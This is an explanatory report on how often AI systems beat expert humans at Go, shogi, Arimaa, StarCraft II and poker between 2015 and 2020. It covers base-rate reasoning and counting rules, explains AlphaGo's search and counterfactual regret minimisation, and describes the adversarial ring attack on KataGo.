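# How often AI beat expert humans in narrow contests, 2015–2020

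## What the base rate measures and how contests are counted

Between 2015 and 2020, research groups arranged matches between AI systems and expert humans. The contests included Go, poker, StarCraft II and simulated dogfights between fighter aircraft, and the AI systems won many of them and lost some. A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind in which a given outcome occurred. The past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to count are called the reference class. To estimate the probability that an AI system will win a new match, the forecaster can start with the base rate, then adjust for details such as the developer's earlier work, the difficulty of the game and the opponent's form. For example, if AI systems won seven of the last ten comparable matches, the forecaster starts at 70%.

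People tend to neglect the base rate. Beck's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* describes an experiment that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973. They gave participants personality sketches and told one group that the sketches came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told the other group the reverse. Participants judged each person by the sketch and largely ignored the proportions. Someone reading about a brilliant new poker program could similarly judge it by its description and ignore how often AI has beaten experts in past contests.

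A base rate for matches is weaker than a base rate for hair colour, though. If 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having it. Beck contrasts this with North Korean missile tests. If a test took place in 5% of past years, then 5% is a sensible starting estimate for next year, but the actual chance isn't fixed at 5%, because the timing of tests depends on politics. Matches between machines and experts resemble the missile tests because developers choose when to issue a challenge and the programs change from one year to the next.

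### One history, several rates

In an invented history, machines have played ten series against experts, four at board games, three at card games and three at video games, and have won six. Four of the ten opponents were reigning champions, and the machines beat one of them. At cards, the machines won one of three series and lost to the only champion they faced. A developer now announces a match against the champion of another card game.

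| Cases counted | Machine wins | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All series | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Series at card games | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Series against reigning champions | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Series against champions at card games | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Kinds of game with at least one machine win | 3 of 3 | 100% |

Base rates for real questions also depend on the reference class chosen. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a teaching text on forecasting, estimates in three ways the chance that Joe Biden, then 288 days into his term, would still be president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 ran to completion, or 84%. Excluding the five presidents who had left office by day 288 raises the figure to 92%. Death rates for 78-year-old men give 85%.

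The logician John Venn described this trade-off in 1876, writing in a passage that Beck quotes that "the more special the series the better", until there are too few cases to count. The 0% in the table rests on a single match, and few forecasters would bet on it. The choice of class can also be abused. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* cites an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election, partly because it had placed him in a class of media-friendly candidates who "could never be president". No member of that class had ever won, as the article's definition implied. The text recommends using the simplest available class or averaging over several. Fixing the counting rules before looking at the results also helps.

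### The counting rules

A contest is narrow if it has fixed rules, a bounded setting and a clear score. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in nearly the same way, for a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks". Go and poker clearly qualify, while writing a novel does not. A formal debate is borderline because it has rules and a time limit, but an audience has to score it.

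An expert operator is a professional, a top-ranked player, or someone with a formal qualification in the skill. This includes game professionals and military pilots, such as the graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course who lost 5–0 to the agent in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). Morris and colleagues again use a similar definition. They compare machines with adults who have the relevant skill and reserve the label "Expert" for systems at or above the 90th percentile of that group.

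Requiring a rank or qualification excludes opponents whose reputation comes from publicity. In 1962 a draughts program by Arthur Samuel beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM's *Research News* described as a former champion of Connecticut. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* quotes the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who says that Nealey didn't win the state title until 1966 and played in none of the premier events.

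This report counts contests by series, meaning one arranged set of games between one AI system and one human or team. The AI wins a series if it finishes ahead on the agreed score. Other units give very different results for the same events. One example is AlphaStar, a StarCraft II system from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. According to the timeline in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), it won five games against the professional TLO and five against a higher-ranked professional, MaNa, in December 2018, then lost a single live game to MaNa in January 2019. AlphaStar therefore won ten of eleven games (91%) but two of three series. AI has one success in one attempt if we count by type of game, while the count by system depends on whether the modified version that lost in January was still the same system.

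Counting individual games exaggerates the amount of evidence, because five games between the same two players within a day or so are close to five measurements of the same thing. Counting types of game leaves out AI's defeats. Counting each series once avoids both problems, but it gives a one-game exhibition the same weight as a match lasting weeks.

The count covers series played from the start of 2015 to the end of 2020. Counting by date of announcement would give different results, because DeepMind did not announce AlphaStar's December 2018 wins until 24 January 2019. The six-year window is a compromise of the kind Venn described. A longer window would include more matches, but the programs in them would have less in common with the next program.

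### Beating one expert, the best, or anyone

A report that AI has "beaten humans" at a game may mean only that it has beaten one expert. AlphaStar, for example, beat MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 StarCraft II World Championship Series Circuit. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that this win does not make AlphaStar the stronger player in general. It does suggest that AlphaStar played at a broadly high professional level.

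Beating the best human player is harder than beating other experts, and it usually happens later. In Go, AlphaGo defeated a European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, in March 2016, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) dates superhuman play to 2017. A prediction that AI would beat humans at Go in 2016 could therefore be late, right or early, depending on which of these milestones it meant.

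Winning reliably against anyone is harder still, because some opponents look for the machine's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human in ordinary play. The attacker won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the method and consistently beat superhuman programs without computer help.

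The weakness was hard to remove. KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and the updated program defended well against the original attacker. But *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports training new attackers, one of which won 91% of games against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023. Two other defences tested in the paper also failed. So as late as 2024, eight years after Lee Sedol's defeat, leading Go programs still could not reliably beat every opponent.

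The forum post *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"* makes the same distinction, and cites chess as a game in which even an opponent looking for weaknesses loses to the computer. A commenter proposes measuring the gap using two players: the highest-ranked player whom the machine beats more than 40% of the time, and the lowest-ranked player who beats the machine more than 60% of the time. The commenter admits that the cut-offs are arbitrary, but the idea is good. If a machine beats the champion but regularly loses to a club player, it has an exploitable flaw that a single win rate wouldn't show.

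A win over any one expert counts toward the base rate, and series against the reigning best are also tallied separately. A short series cannot establish that a machine can reliably beat any opponent, which would take a long period of open play against people with a reason to look for its weaknesses.

### Two hard cases

Some systems reached a high rank on a public server without a staged match, meaning a series arranged in advance against named humans. In July 2019 DeepMind and Blizzard, the publisher of StarCraft II, announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously on the game's European ladder against players who had opted in. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar earned a Grandmaster rating with each of the game's three races, above 99.8% of officially ranked players. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone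 at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) described this as an ability to defeat 99.8% of human players. That claim goes somewhat further than the rating supports, and it doesn't cover the top 0.2%, where the best professionals would probably be.

*Suphx* (2020) covers 5,760 games that the mahjong program Suphx played on Tenhou, a Japanese mahjong site. The program reached 10 dan, a rank very few humans hold. Its "stable rank", a finer measure of long-run results, was 8.74, compared with 7.46 for top human players over 8,031 games.

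Thousands of ladder games are better evidence of strength than eleven staged ones, but they are hard to count in a win rate. They have no named opponent and no day on which the machine won, and it is unclear whether Suphx's run is one case or 5,760. This report therefore leaves ladder results out of the count of series and treats them as separate evidence. Counting the AlphaStar and Suphx runs as two extra wins would raise the rate.

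The other hard case is a machine that wins with information its opponent lacks. For example, Korzekwa notes that StarCraft's built-in computer player always knows what the other player is doing, which the game hides from humans. Such a win does not count because the two sides are playing under different rules.

AlphaStar's December 2018 wins are less clear. The "fog of war" hid enemy activity from it, but it saw the rest of the map at once, while a human has to spend actions moving a camera. Korzekwa measured five-second bursts and found that professionals usually peaked at about 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat. In every game it won against MaNa, AlphaStar had a combat burst of nearly 500 or more, with perfect accuracy. Scientific American reported that critics called the matches unfair.

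For the January game, DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera much like a human's, and MaNa won. One game isn't enough to tell whether the camera made the difference, because the new version also had only half as much training, and MaNa may have found a flaw that was there all along. For the ladder games, DeepMind limited AlphaStar's reflexes, and DeepMind (2019) describes the maps and conditions as the same ones human players had.

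This count excludes a win if the machine had information that the rules hide from its opponent. If the machine only got permitted information with less effort, or acted on it faster, the win counts, with a note. Under this rule, AlphaStar's two December series are wins and the January game is a loss.

### How the systems learn and how players are rated

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward (in a game, typically for winning) and adjusts its behaviour to gain more reward. Many game systems begin by imitating humans and then switch to reinforcement learning. AlphaStar and Suphx both did this, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

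In self-play, a system trains against current or earlier copies of itself, which gives it endless opponents of about the right strength. The versions of AlphaStar that beat MaNa had each played the equivalent of hundreds of years of StarCraft. But the copies may share a blind spot and so never exploit it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this explains KataGo's weakness, because the attack still worked on a Go program with a different kind of neural network.

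Tree search means examining possible sequences of future moves before choosing one. Go has far too many sequences to check them all, so KataGo uses a neural network to guide the search. The amount of search is adjustable, and the same network plays better with more of it, so the setting matters when judging a result.

A game has imperfect information when players cannot see everything relevant. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, and mahjong players cannot see the other hands or the tiles still to be drawn. Search is harder in such games because the exact position is hidden from the program.

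An Elo rating is a number for playing strength. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by D points, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win is worth 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76. If there are no draws and the games are independent, a player with a 76% chance in each game wins a best-of-five series about 91% of the time, so counting by series tends to flatter the stronger side. Ratings are comparable only within the pool of players who produced them.

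### Machine wins before 2015

Machines had already competed against human champions in several contests before 2015. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley in 1994 before he withdrew with pancreatic cancer, which gave Chinook the world title without a win in the match. According to AI Impacts, Schaeffer's team weakly solved draughts in 2007, showing that either side can force a draw from the starting position. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat human champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, though it did not have to understand the host's speech.

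## Board games: Go, shogi and Arimaa

At the start of 2015, professional Go players could still beat every program on even terms. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). It is also hard to tell who is ahead in the middle of a game. The best earlier programs judged a position by playing many partly random games from it and averaging the results, which brought them to strong amateur level.

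### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to make the search smaller. A policy network gave each legal move a probability, so the search could concentrate on a few good candidates. A value network estimated which side would win from a given position, so the search didn't have to reach the end of the game.

DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. The network picked the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then improved by reinforcement learning, playing against earlier versions of itself with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a day of training, it beat the original in more than 80% of games.

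The value network learned to predict the winner of games that the improved policy network played against itself. An earlier version trained on human games had memorised them without learning to judge new positions, because consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. The team fixed this by generating 30 million new games and taking one position from each.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with tree search. For each move a in a position s, the program stored three numbers:

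- P(s,a), the probability that the policy network gives the move
- N(s,a), the number of times the search has tried the move
- Q(s,a), the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to

The search consisted of many simulations, each with four steps:

1. Start from the current position and follow the move with the highest Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u is a bonus proportional to P(s,a) / (1 + N(s,a)). Repeat until the path leaves the stored tree.
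2. If simulations have reached the new position often enough, add it to the tree and use the policy network to assign P to its legal moves.
3. Evaluate the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game, which a smaller and much faster network plays out to the end.
4. Update N and Q for every move along the path.

For example, suppose AlphaGo is choosing between two moves, and the bonus is exactly P / (1 + N).

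| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Move A has the better average, but the search has tried B only once, so the next simulation explores B. If that simulation returns an evaluation of 0.20, B's average falls to 0.30 and its bonus to 0.10, for a total of 0.40. The search then goes back to A. In the real program, the bonus also grows with the total number of simulations from that position, so the search eventually returns to moves it has rarely tried.

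AlphaGo used this rule only to choose which branch to explore. When the time for a move ran out, it played the move with the most visits, because a few outlier evaluations can distort an average more easily than a visit count.

Surprisingly, the network that imitated humans worked better inside the search than the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans consider a more diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

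Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It evaluated positions with a neural network and by playing quick simulated games to the end, and both methods contributed to its strength. The full version had an Elo rating of 2890, compared with 2177 for a version without the quick games. By the Elo formula, that gap gives the full version an expected score of about 98% against the weaker one.

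### AlphaGo's matches

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional (the top rank is 9 dan) who had won the European championship three years running. They played in London from 5 to 9 October 2015, and AlphaGo ran on a network of machines with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. AlphaGo won the five formal games 5–0, with each side given an hour plus three overtime periods of 30 seconds. It also won 3–2 in five informal games played with only the overtime periods.

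Fan Hui chose the playing conditions, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match. The series therefore counts as a 5–0 win, though the informal games show that such a score doesn't mean the loser had no chance. DeepMind did not disclose the match until 27 January 2016, and this delay matters for the question of bias.

Lee Sedol was a much stronger opponent. He played AlphaGo in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, with two hours each plus overtime. AlphaGo won the first three games, which settled the match, and won 4–1 overall. Lee won the fourth game on 13 March. His 78th move, a wedge into the centre of the board, turned a difficult position around, and AlphaGo replied with several poor moves and later resigned. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. This may have mattered because the search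 rule gives a move with a tiny P a tiny bonus, so the search may hardly explore it.

The famous 4–1 score is only limited evidence that the winner was the stronger player. If two players are equally strong, each has about a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five.

Online games provided much stronger evidence. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an account called Master won 60 straight games against professionals on public Go servers, and DeepMind then revealed that it was a new version of AlphaGo. Even a player with a 95% chance of winning each game would have less than a 5% chance of winning 60 in a row. The games were fast, though, which probably hurt the humans more than the program. This report's count excludes them, as it does AlphaStar's ladder games.

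In May 2017 the same version of AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, at a summit in Wuzhen, China. Each side had three hours plus overtime. AlphaGo won 3–0, the first game by half a point and the other two by resignation. The first game was probably less close than the half-point margin suggests, because AlphaGo was trained to win regardless of the margin. At the summit, AlphaGo also beat a team of five Chinese professionals who could discuss their moves. DeepMind then retired the program from competition.

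### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, started from random play and trained only by self-play, without any human games. DeepMind also merged the policy and value networks into one, stopped using quick simulated games to evaluate positions, and replaced most of the hand-chosen inputs with the positions of the stones. The new program was simpler than the original and much stronger, winning 100–0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol.

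AlphaZero followed within two months and removed the parts of the system that were specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the program was given only the rules of each game and surpassed the best existing programs at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours of training. Only its learning method was general; as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

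The published tests of both systems were against programs. AlphaZero played AlphaGo Zero at Go, Stockfish at chess and Elmo at shogi. It won 90 of its 100 games against Elmo, lost 8 and drew 2. Neither system therefore adds a series to the count, although both would almost certainly have beaten any human who played them normally. This inference assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C, which is usually true in Go but was not true of the attacks on KataGo.

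### DeepZenGo and ELF OpenGo

Other developers were well behind DeepMind. On 23 March 2016, eight days after Lee's match ended, the Japanese program Zen beat the professional Kobayashi Koichi, but only with a three-stone head start. Handicap games don't count as wins over an expert, because the two sides don't start equal.

Zen's developers then added deep neural networks and called the new version DeepZenGo. In November 2016 it played a match without a handicap against Cho Chikun, a veteran 9-dan professional who had won many Japanese titles. Cho won the first and third games to take the series 2–1. In March 2017 DeepZenGo played three leading professionals in a small tournament in Osaka. It lost to Mi Yuting of China and Park Junghwan of South Korea and beat Iyama Yuta of Japan.

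The gap between developers soon closed. Wang and colleagues note that ELF OpenGo, an open-source program from Facebook, won all 20 games against four professionals in the world's top 30. Facebook had published the program's results by 2019.

### Shogi

In shogi, or Japanese chess, players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, so there are more possible moves than in chess and the board doesn't empty out toward the end. Programs had beaten professionals before 2015. In the 2014 Denō-sen, which matched five professionals against five programs, the programs won four of the five games.

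The professionals won the 2015 edition 3–2. They had been able to practise against the programs beforehand, and two of their three wins involved a flaw in the program. Takuya Nagase moved a bishop into the promotion zone without promoting it, which is almost never useful. His opponent, Selene, could not process the move and lost by illegally leaving its king in check, though Nagase seems to have been winning anyway. Chikara Akutsu lured AWAKE into dropping a bishop where he could trap it, a trick that an amateur had already used against the program, and AWAKE's programmer resigned after 21 moves. Shintarō Saitō beat Apery in a more ordinary game. YaneuraOu and Ponanza won the other two games.

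Each of these games paired a different program with a different person, so under the counting rules they are five one-game series. Counting the event as a single team contest would give one human win instead.

In 2016 the organisers switched to a two-game match between the winners of a computer tournament and a tournament for professionals. The program Ponanza beat Takayuki Yamasaki 2–0 that spring. A year later it beat Amahiko Satō 2–0 while he held the title of Meijin, one of the most prestigious in shogi. The organisers then ended the event.

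### Arimaa

Arimaa is less well known. The computer engineer Omar Syed designed it to be played with an ordinary chess set and to be easy for people to learn but hard for computers. Before the game starts, each player arranges their own pieces in one of 64,864,800 possible ways, which makes it very hard to prepare a program with stored openings. In 2002 Syed offered $10,000 to the first program that could beat three top-ranked humans, each in a three-game series, on ordinary hardware. The offer was to run until 2020.

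A program called Sharp won the Arimaa prize in 2015 with a total score of 7–2. It had to win all three series, so it must have won one 3–0 and the other two 2–1. Sharp used a refined version of the search that chess programs had relied on for decades, and it had no deep neural network. Its author, David Wu, later wrote the Go program KataGo.

### The board-game series

Scores in the table give the AI's wins first.

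| Date | Game | AI system | Opponent | Score | Series won by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Arimaa | Sharp | Three top-ranked players | 7–2 in total | 3 of 3 |
| March–April 2015 | Shogi | Five programs | Five professionals | 2–3 in total | 2 of 5 |
| October 2015 | Go | AlphaGo | Fan Hui | 5–0 | 1 of 1 |
| March 2016 | Go | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 1 of 1 |
| April–May 2016 | Shogi | Ponanza | Takayuki Yamasaki | 2–0 | 1 of 1 |
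| November 2016 | Go | DeepZenGo | Cho Chikun | 1–2 | 0 of 1 |
| March 2017 | Go | DeepZenGo | Mi, Park and Iyama | 1–2 in total | 1 of 3 |
| April–May 2017 | Shogi | Ponanza | Amahiko Satō | 2–0 | 1 of 1 |
| May 2017 | Go | AlphaGo | Ke Jie | 3–0 | 1 of 1 |
| May 2017 | Go | AlphaGo | Team of five professionals | 1–0 | 1 of 1 |
| By 2019 | Go | ELF OpenGo | Four professionals | 20–0 in total | 4 of 4 |

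The table is probably incomplete, because Go programs also played less publicised games against professionals. AlphaGo lost none of the series listed. A count of only DeepMind's matches would miss every series that humans won in Go and shogi.

### The attack on KataGo

None of AlphaGo's opponents could spend months practising against it to find a mistake it would repeat. Researchers used a second program to do this against KataGo.

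KataGo learns by self-play, like AlphaGo Zero. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. When the attacker searched ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary program treats its opponent as a copy of itself. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker's win rate rose.

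The first attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

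Repeating the training against the patched program produced a more serious attack. The attacker builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't, and the attacker captures it all at once. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

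More search helped KataGo only a little. KataGo measures its search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. The attacker's 97% win rate was against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level of play the researchers estimate is already well beyond the best humans. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

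Yet human amateurs beat the attacker. KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would beat the attacker, but the attacker beats KataGo. An Elo rating cannot represent this cycle because it ranks all players on a single scale.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He even won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start that would let a professional beat almost anyone. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy. Other players have used it against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt, so the flaw isn't unique to KataGo.

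Nobody can test the retired AlphaGo in this way, but Wang and colleagues cite a separate team that attacked a private replica of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the replica used 800 visits. I expect the AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie had a comparable weakness, but he could not realistically have found it in three games.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

Wu began adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training in December 2022, at first in 0.08% of games. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a network using just 32 visits. After further training against the updated networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

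Tseng and colleagues tested two other defences. In the first, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives some of their results. Its figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

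| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | Ring, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
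| After nine rounds of arms race | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks are all variants of the ring attack. The variants look much alike to a human and are about equally easy to stop, but a network that had learned to handle one often failed against another.

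The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the table did well against 512 visits but almost never won against 4,096. Stopping a known attack also took little effort compared with finding a new one, so defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the vulnerability. But as of the May 2024 network, a determined attacker could still beat KataGo more often than not, even when KataGo searched enough to play far above human strength.

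### The 2026 handicap match

In ordinary play, top humans remain well behind AI. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin said before the match that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead.

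Shin lost the first game after an unusual early move by KataGo upset his preparation. He won the second by 4.5 points. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he followed a memorised sequence of more than 50 moves, then abandoned his plan and cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two. He won the third game by 11.5 points, taking the series 2–1.

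Many experts had thought a single win would be a success, and some analysts had suggested a human might need a six-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Two stones were enough on this occasion, though Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that handicap. His games are evidence about the gap in normal play but provide little about the ring attack, which he did not use and which needs no handicap.

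KataGo's training site lists a new, very strong network added on 8 April 2026, almost two years after the newest one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. The win rates from their experiments may not hold against the new network, but each earlier network that Wu had trained against the ring attack lost to a retrained attacker.

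## Poker and mahjong

In Go, shogi and Arimaa, both players see the whole position, but poker players hide their cards from each other, so the kind of search AlphaGo used fails in poker. Most poker research used heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, which has two players. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet), or raise by any amount up to their remaining chips.

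Before each hand, one player puts in a forced bet called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, and that professionals consider an edge of 50 mbb per hand sizable.

### Why hidden cards defeat tree search

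Tree search relies on estimating the value of the positions it reaches. This works in chess because a position has the same value however the players got there. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who helped develop three of the four poker programs described below, uses rock-paper-scissors to show what goes wrong when information is hidden. In its example, Player 1 chooses first but keeps the choice secret until Player 2 has chosen. Player 1 searches one move ahead and assumes that Player 2 will pick each option a third of the time, which is the best strategy. Rock, paper and scissors then all have a value of zero, so the search may recommend always playing rock. An opponent would switch to paper and win every round.

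In rock-paper-scissors, the value of rock depends on how often a player chooses it, so a search can't assign it a fixed value. Poker has the same problem. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents will learn to fold. A program therefore has to plan for every hand it could hold, not just the one it has.

The usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players alternate seats. In rock-paper-scissors, such a strategy only ties on average. In poker, it wins without trying to exploit anyone, because opponents make mistakes that lose chips.

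The guarantee doesn't hold with six players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player picks their place from a different equilibrium, the players probably won't end up evenly spaced. Equilibria are also very hard to compute for more than two players. For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm aimed instead for a program that beat professionals in practice.

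### Counterfactual regret minimisation

All four poker programs used forms of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method of self-play that starts with random moves. The regret for an action is the total extra payoff that a player would have earned by always choosing it:

R_T(a) = Σ [u_t(a) − u_t(σ_t)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T

Here u_t(a) is the payoff of action a in round t, and u_t(σ_t) is the expected payoff of the strategy the player actually used. A rule called regret matching then chooses each action in proportion to its positive regret:

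σ_{T+1}(a) = max(R_T(a), 0) / Σ_b max(R_T(b), 0)

If no action has positive regret, the player chooses among them at random.

For example, suppose a player uses this rule in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. The opponent plays rock in the first round and scissors in the second.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy in round 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
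| Payoff against rock | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Regret after round 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Strategy in round 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff against scissors | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Regret added in round 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Regret after round 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategy in round 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The expected payoff in round 1 is 0, so the regrets equal the payoffs. In round 2 the player always chooses paper and loses 1, so each action's added regret is its payoff plus 1. The strategy swings widely from round to round, but if both players learn this way, their average strategies approach one third for each option.

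CFR applies this idea to every decision point in a game. After a simulated hand, the program reviews one player's decisions and uses both players' strategies to calculate what the alternatives would have earned. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy converges to an equilibrium.

No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many for CFR to visit. Early programs solved a smaller version of the game that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes, leaving about 10^14 situations. If an opponent bet another amount, the program treated it as one of the allowed sizes.

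### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

The University of Alberta's program Polaris had beaten professionals in 2008 at limit hold'em, a much smaller game in which all bets are a fixed size. The first no-limit match took place at a Pittsburgh casino from 24 April to 8 May 2015. Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played 20,000 hands against each of four specialists, Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, a margin of about 92 mbb per hand. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015), by one of Claudico's developers, describes the match.

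The players shared a $100,000 prize pool, though the chips themselves were not real money. Each player received at least $10,000, and the remaining $60,000 was split in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the lowest scorer. By this formula, Li, who won the most chips, earned about $44,700.

Some of Claudico's worst mistakes came from rounding bets. In one hand, it treated a raise as a call, so it underestimated the pot. It later folded a strong hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips. Polk considered such errors Claudico's biggest weakness. He thought it played best in the last betting round, where it calculated a new strategy during the hand.

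Carnegie Mellon called the result a statistical tie because the professionals' lead fell just short of significance (Spice and Watts, 2015, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*). Sandholm added that the lead was less than half a percent of the $170 million in chips bet. Polk replied, "I wouldn't say that's a tie" (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*). A week before calling the result a tie, the university had said that the match's design would ensure a scientifically significant outcome (Walters and Watts, 2015, *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"*).

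Polk had the better argument. Total bets are a poor measure because even a large edge in poker is small compared with the amount wagered. Ganzfried reports that the result was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. If the test was two-tailed, the 95% interval ran from roughly even to a human edge of nearly 200 mbb. That is weak evidence that the humans were better and no evidence that the sides were equal. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later review, nevertheless repeated the claim of a "tie".

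Claudico lost this series under the counting rules, which use the final score. The match counts as one series against a team because each human had a partner who played the same deals with the cards reversed, so good luck for one was bad luck for the other. This cancels some of the luck in the pair's total but not in an individual's, so Claudico's lead of 80,482 chips over Les means little.

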